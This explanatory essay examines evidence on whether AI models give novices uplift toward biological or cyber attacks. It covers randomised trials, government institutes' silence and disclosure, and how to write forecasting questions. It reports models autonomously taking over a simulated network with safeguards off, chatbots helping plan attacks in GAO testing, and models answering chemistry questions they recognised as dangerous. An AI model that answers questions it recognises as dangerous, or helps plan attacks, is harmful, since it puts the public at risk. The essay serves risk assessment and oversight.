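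After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. It deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing those results, but it is still reasonable evidence against an average uplift of, say, fivefold from these models.

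Counting only completed sequences also hides partial progress. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, where 55% did. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn faster progress into a finished product, but the trial did not test this. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, limits its claim that AI gave no significant advantage to "our most demanding measure".

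The trial was also easier in some ways than making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or join the tasks into one continuous project, so even the nine who completed the sequence had not shown that they could make a weapon.

### How the task and the model change the answer

The month the trial came out, Zhang and colleagues published an apparently opposite result. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They differed mainly in their tasks, since Zhang and colleagues set questions and programming problems that participants could finish at a computer. If a government published only one of these studies, AI would look either very helpful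 to novices or nearly useless, depending on whether the government chose the computer study or the laboratory trial.

It is tempting to explain the gap by saying that AI can't teach people to use their hands. That is probably only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for the cloning task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces. But many had requested several, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. By the new count, only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part changes from

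12 / 56 ≈ 21%

to

12 / 29 ≈ 41%.

Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, but does not show how much. Nobody has repeated the trial with the new models, and the people who chose correctly in the original trial may also have been better at laboratory work.

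### Old models and slow trials

The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended on 22 August 2025. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, says four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers can run on each new model. The results would come too late for models that anyone can download.

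This trial's results also needed approval before outsiders could see them. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), each had a representative on the board.

The results were still useful to forecasters. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but participants in both conditions did worse than that. After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, the forecasters agreed more closely about biological risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in novices' laboratory success, a human-caused outbreak would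 be only about twice as likely.

The UK institute has since commissioned a randomised uplift trial in cyber. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks, so the trial could detect only a very large uplift on those. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. The estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

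Half of the people with AI had requests refused, so this trial, unlike the laboratory trial, partly measured the effect of safeguards. Its models included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By the time the results came out on 28 May 2026, the UK institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network attack by itself. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much a novice could do with the best model available that month.

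No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. UK AISI has done its own laboratory studies and hopes to release more of the results. In December 2025 it wrote that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But more motivated novices may have both used the model more and worked harder, and in Active Site's trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture. UK AISI gave no success rate for its studies and no comparison with people who had only the internet. Its statement that novices can succeed would be true even if AI made no difference, since more than half of the internet-only group in Active Site's trial succeeded at cell culture.

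## How far should silence move an estimate of uplift?

Neither institute appears to have published a trial showing how much a 2026 model helps novices in the laboratory. That silence should move an estimate of the danger only to the extent that its probability depends on whether the model gives real uplift. If an institute would have published nothing either way, its silence should leave the estimate unchanged.

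### The chance of a public warning

Suppose that a model does give real uplift, meaning a gain large enough that an institute would want to warn people about it. The public hears of it only if the finding survives every stage from access to publication. Nobody outside has the data to estimate the odds at each stage, so these numbers are illustrative:

- The institute gets the model in a usable form: 0.8.
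- Staff run a test that could reveal the uplift: 0.6.
- The test does reveal it: 0.7.
- The finding gets past the developer and the government and into print: 0.3.

The chance of a public warning is then

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10.

So the chance that real uplift would lead to a warning is about one in ten. Review and clearance stop the largest share of findings, but even if every finding got past the developer and the government, the chance of a warning would be only 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

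Each number is the chance of passing a step given that the uplift is real and the earlier steps succeeded. This condition matters most for the 0.3, which should be the publication rate for alarming findings, because an institute might publish most of its findings but few of the alarming ones.

### Three cases

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of real uplift at 30% before considering the silence. Suppose also that, if the uplift is real, there is a 10% chance of a warning and a 5% chance that testers miss the uplift and the institute publishes a clean result. That leaves an 85% chance of silence.

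If the model gives no uplift, the chance of silence depends on how often the institute publishes clean results, assuming it never publishes a false warning. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical models like this one, of which 300 give uplift and 700 don't, under three publication habits. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Chance of silence with uplift | Chance of silence without uplift | Silent models that give uplift |
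|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The institute rarely publishes clean results | 0.85 | 0.94 | 255 of 913, or 28% |
| (b) The institute often publishes clean results | 0.85 | 0.60 | 255 of 675, or 38% |
| (c) All publication has stopped | 1 | 1 | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |

In case (a), silence is slightly reassuring, because a dangerous model is occasionally reported on and a harmless one almost never is. In case (b), silence is a bad sign, because a harmless model would often have received a clean report by now. In case (c), the forecaster learns nothing from silence.

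Case (b) probably overstates how much silence should raise the estimate, because an institute that publishes more clean results will also publish more mistaken ones. If the chance of a mistaken clean result were 20% instead of 5%, the probability of silence given uplift would be 0.70, and the estimate would rise only to 33%.

Silence is not very reassuring while warnings are this rare. Even if the institute never published a clean result, correct or mistaken, silence would lower the estimate only from 30% to 28%. Silence would lower it below 10% only if the institute warned the public about at least 74% of the models that give uplift, which would require each of the four steps to succeed about 93% of the time. Silence could raise the estimate by much more than it could lower it. If the institute published clean results on 90% of harmless models and still made few mistakes, a missing report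 would raise the estimate to 78%.

Counting each silent month as new evidence is also a mistake, because a single decision not to publish could explain many silent months. A forecaster who applied the case (a) adjustment for each of ten silent months would lower a 30% estimate to about 14%.

### A missing domain, a missing model and a halt

The UK AISI's newest cyber report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is a good example of a missing domain. Published on 1 December, it describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost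 $168.

The report contains nothing on biology. The institute has not been publishing biology scores for named models, so the gap would be there whether or not Astra could help someone make a weapon. This is close to case (c), so the gap gives readers little reason to suspect that the institute hid a finding, and it should barely move their estimate of biological uplift. The gap would matter more if the institute had published a biology result for each of OpenAI's last five models and then left out the sixth.

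The institute may also have raised a concern privately. Its chemical and biological team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). OpenAI and the responsible minister could therefore know about a biological danger unknown to the public.

A forecaster could still reasonably raise the biology estimate because of the published cyber result, but not because of the silence on biology. AISI wrote that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and a model that does this on a computer network may be better at other scientific work too.

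Even in cyber, the report leaves out uplift in the strict sense. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The $168 cost is therefore not a good estimate of what an amateur would have to spend to attack a real company.

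When a whole model is missing, a forecaster may not know why. Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that the UK institute tested a model as usual, with the probabilities in case (b), and that some policy kept the model out of its hands. Under the policy silence is certain, so the combined probabilities are

With uplift: (0.85 + 1) / 2 = 0.925

Without uplift: (0.60 + 1) / 2 = 0.80.

The estimate rises from 30% to 33%. If the reader then learns that the policy caused the silence and covered every new model, the estimate returns to 30%. This probably applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, since American policy most likely kept it from the British testers.

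The reported halt at the US institute is the closest real example of case (c), at least for American models. A forecaster should ignore the institute's silence about any model released after June, and may have to keep doing so for a long time. Hindustan Times reported that analysts expected the institute to stop sharing findings if security agencies gained more control.

The decision to stop publishing could be evidence of uplift, because officials may be quicker to stop when they have something alarming to hide. If a halt were 1.2 times as likely with uplift as without it, learning of the halt would raise the estimated probability of uplift from 30% to 34%. For biological uplift the factor is probably closer to 1, since the reported motives for the halt were cybersecurity and a dispute over who controls testing.

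Some results also reach the public through partners, so a forecaster who watches only the US institute's own website may miss some of its work. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the institute, and reported results from about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best about 67%. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually still answered it. Accuracy on a question set doesn't measure how much uplift a novice could get, which Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study.

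### Why economists read silence as bad news, and when they don't

Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that silence is always bad news. They usually credit it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. It concerns a sender, such as a company, that can either prove how good its product is or say nothing.

Suppose AI models have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), each score is equally common, and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If every developer kept its score secret, customers would assume the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would do better by publishing. Customers would then assume that a silent developer had a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so developers with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would have nothing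 to gain by publishing, so customers could take silence to mean the worst score.

Government testing meets few of the conditions this argument depends on. If the argument did apply to the institutes, every missing result would be alarming.

Customers have to know that the developer has a score. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't, a sender (such as a developer) with bad evidence can pretend to have none, because a sender with no evidence can't prove that it has none (summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, 2019).

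To adapt the example, take 100 developers, of which 50 have never tested their models and 10 have each score from 1 to 5. Customers treat an untested model as average. If the developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the 70 silent developers have an average of

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.6.

A developer whose model scores 3 does better by publishing, but one whose model scores 2 does better by staying silent, because outsiders can't tell its model from an untested one, so the process stops there. Silence is still mildly bad news, since silent models average 2.6 against 3 overall, but it no longer shows that a model is among the worst. Outsiders are usually in this position with the institutes, because they rarely know whether anyone tested a given model for a given risk.

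Unravelling also requires that disclosure be possible. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling is prevented only if some senders face a disclosure cost so high that they would rather reveal the worst possible information for free than bear that cost to reveal their own. The paper is about company managers and investors, but a government ban on publication seems to fit, since an official who broke one could lose a job or face prosecution. If the ban covers good and bad scores alike, case (c) applies again, so the silent developers in the example have an average score of 3 and customers learn nothing from their silence.

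Smaller disclosure costs can lead some senders to stay silent while others disclose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders whose information gets out of date. Those with fresh information pay to certify it, and those whose information is old enough don't. Similarly, an institute may not publish results about a model that customers stopped using months ago.

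*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that the classical argument assumes every sender wants to push beliefs in the same direction. A developer wants its model to look safe. An institute's staff may want to publish a danger so that people can prepare for it, while their government may want the country's products to look good. If the staff had their way, the unravelling would run in reverse. They would publish the most alarming results first, and silence would suggest a harmless model. Outsiders who don't know whose wishes prevail can't tell whether silence should raise or lower their estimate of uplift.

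Unravelling also fails when the audience can respond in only a few ways. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives the example of a policymaker who chooses among a few policies. Suppose a minister will allow any model with an expected safety score of at least 2.5. If every developer stays silent, the minister expects each model to score 3 and allows them all, so no developer has a reason to publish.

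A developer's silence is stronger evidence of a worrying result than an institute's, because a developer usually knows what the institute found, wants to look safe, and can describe the result in its own system card. Suppose a company regularly reported an institute's biology findings, then confirmed that the institute had tested its newest model but left out the result. That omission would justify raising the estimate of uplift more than the institute's own silence would. It still wouldn't prove that the result was worrying, because the government might have forbidden the company to publish it.

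### Writing questions that silence can't settle

Forecasting sites and prediction markets publish probabilities that officials could use while they wait for better evidence. But many of the questions are settled by what an institute or a company announces, and officials can easily mistake a forecast of an announcement for a forecast about uplift.

With the numbers above, the chance that uplift is real and leads to a public warning is

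30% × 10% = 3%.

If a forecasting question resolves to "Yes" only if an institute issues a warning, a well-informed forecaster should answer about 3%. Someone who took this as the chance of uplift would be wrong by a factor of ten. Asking separately whether uplift exists and whether an institute will say so avoids this error.

Some real forecasting questions at least define clearly what is being forecast. *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (Metaculus, 2025) concerns when the company will report a certain level of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Only one forecaster had answered, giving a date after June 2036. Google could reach that level without reporting it, so the forecast doesn't imply that its models will be harmless until then. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman,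 2025) covers only access and outside testing. Its 49 forecasters put the chance of such a release at 60%.

Other questions don't separate whether a model reached a threshold from whether its developer disclosed it. *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* offers the answer "None known to be reached by January 1, 2030". That answer would be correct if no model had reached any of the thresholds, or if one had but its developer had not disclosed it.

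The Manifold question *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* has a similar problem. Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. One trader warned that even if a company's internal tests justified a "Yes", the public might hear only a vague statement about a "concerning and extensive capacity". The question's creator replied that this would be too vague to count, and wasn't sure that the companies would disclose the risk levels their models had reached. The market could therefore settle on "No" when the true answer was "Yes".

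Questions about the institutes should also name their successors. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, Manifold had two similar questions about its survival. *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* resolved to "Yes", after a trader argued that the new centre had replaced the institute. *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* resolved to "No", because the change was considered a restructuring of the same organisation. Both answers are defensible because the wording differed, but someone who made the same prediction about the institute on both questions could win one bet and lose the other.

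Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* avoided this with an added note that it would count the new centre's funding if the centre succeeded the institute. Naming one successor wasn't enough for long, because the centre changed its name again in 2026, so it is safer to write "any body that takes over its model testing".

Forecasting questions should rely on sources that don't need a government institute's permission to publish. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices is the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute scored predictions of the trial's results without waiting for a government, and found that professional forecasters did better than experts in biosecurity or virology. The Government Accountability Office's covert test of chatbots would be a poor fallback for a question about uplift, because it had no group working without AI. Reuters found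 that the Commerce Department deleted its own announcement of three testing agreements within a week, so questions should also accept archived copies.

A forecasting question should set one date for the tests and a later closing date for the evidence, because results can take months to be published. The Government Accountability Office tested the chatbots in spring 2026 but did not release its report until November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). A question about the state of AI in June that closed in September would have missed that report.

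Loose wording can make a question hard to resolve even when everyone has the facts. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured animal product. By the end of 2021 the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly" meant. "Significant uplift" is vague in the same way. Metaculus asks question writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened, and generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

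### A question rewritten

At least one prediction market on uplift uses the institutes as sources. *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, on Manifold, covers people with a high-school education and closes at the end of 2029. The very few traders who had taken part put the chance at 70%. The market resolves to "Yes" if any one of five things happens, including an explicit statement by the British or American institute, or by two other bodies, that AI has "materially lowered barriers" for non-experts.

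The question has several flaws. It calls the British body the "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute" and uses the American body's name from before June 2025. It doesn't define "materially". New regulations that cite the risk as their justification would be enough for a "Yes", even if the regulators had no evidence of uplift. The criteria also don't specify the outcome if none of the five events occurs, so silence would presumably mean "No". The question's creator invited suggestions for improving the criteria.

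The rewritten version has two questions. It covers only biology to keep it short, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would each need separate questions.

**Question 1: does uplift exist?** *In a randomised trial that starts in 2028 or 2029, will novices with AI be at least twice as likely as novices with only the internet to complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for making a biological weapon?*

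- Novices are people with no university-level laboratory training. The AI group uses at least one general-purpose model released in 2028 or later, with its safeguards turned off.
- A trial by anyone counts, whether or not a government took part, if the results are public by 30 June 2031. If there are several, use the largest.
- Resolve to "Yes" if the AI group's success rate is at least twice the other group's and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 1.
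- Resolve to "No" if that interval lies entirely below 2.
- Otherwise, including when no trial appears, annul the question.

**Question 2: will an institute say so?** *By 31 December 2029, will the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or any body that takes over the model testing of either, publish a controlled comparison in which AI at least doubled novices' success at a laboratory task?*

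- A joint report counts if it names the institute as an author. Archived copies count.
- If nothing appears, resolve to "No".

Silence is a valid "No" to the second question, because that question is about publication. It affects the first question only by making an annulment more likely.

Under rules like these, a question on the 2025 trial would have been void because the confidence interval on the main measure ran from below 1 to above 2. A looser question might have resolved to "No" because the researchers found no significant difference.

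The new wording doesn't cover everything in the original question. A harmless task is only a substitute for one involving a weapon, and the threshold of 2 is arbitrary. A ratio also doesn't show the starting rate, so forecasters should give their expected success rates as well.

### Do annulled questions teach anything?

One objection to the first question is that it may well be annulled. Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, and if the question is annulled, they could spend hours on it and learn nothing. A question that resolves to "No" on silence would at least give them a score.

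That score would be misleading, though. If uplift is real and no institute announces it, a forecaster who answered 70% scores badly and one who answered 3% scores very well. After enough such questions, forecasters would become good at predicting what institutes publish, and both they and their readers might mistake this for skill at judging uplift. The second question also trains forecasters to predict publication, but it is explicitly about publication, and it always resolves.

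Annulment has a more serious problem, because it can bring selective publication back into the forecast. A forecaster who expects no score from a void question will sensibly estimate the chance of "Yes" given that the question resolves. Suppose again that the chance of uplift is 30%, and that a decisive trial becomes public 10% of the time if uplift is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. Then the best answer to the first question is

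(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 10%.

A reader who treated this as the chance of uplift would be too optimistic by a factor of three. The annulment rule stops silence from counting as "No", but it can't recover withheld results.

The best remedy is a trial whose organisers commit, before they know the main result, to publishing it. If decisive results come out equally often in both worlds, the distortion disappears and the best answer is 30%. The organisers might still need an exception for details that could help an attacker, but they would have to limit it to the methods, because a right to withhold the success rates would bring the distortion back.

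If nobody will make that commitment, a forecasting site can add a third question, on whether the first will be annulled. That question always resolves, so forecasters get some practice from it. If forecasters expect an annulment, readers will also know in advance that the uplift forecast depends heavily on which results become public.
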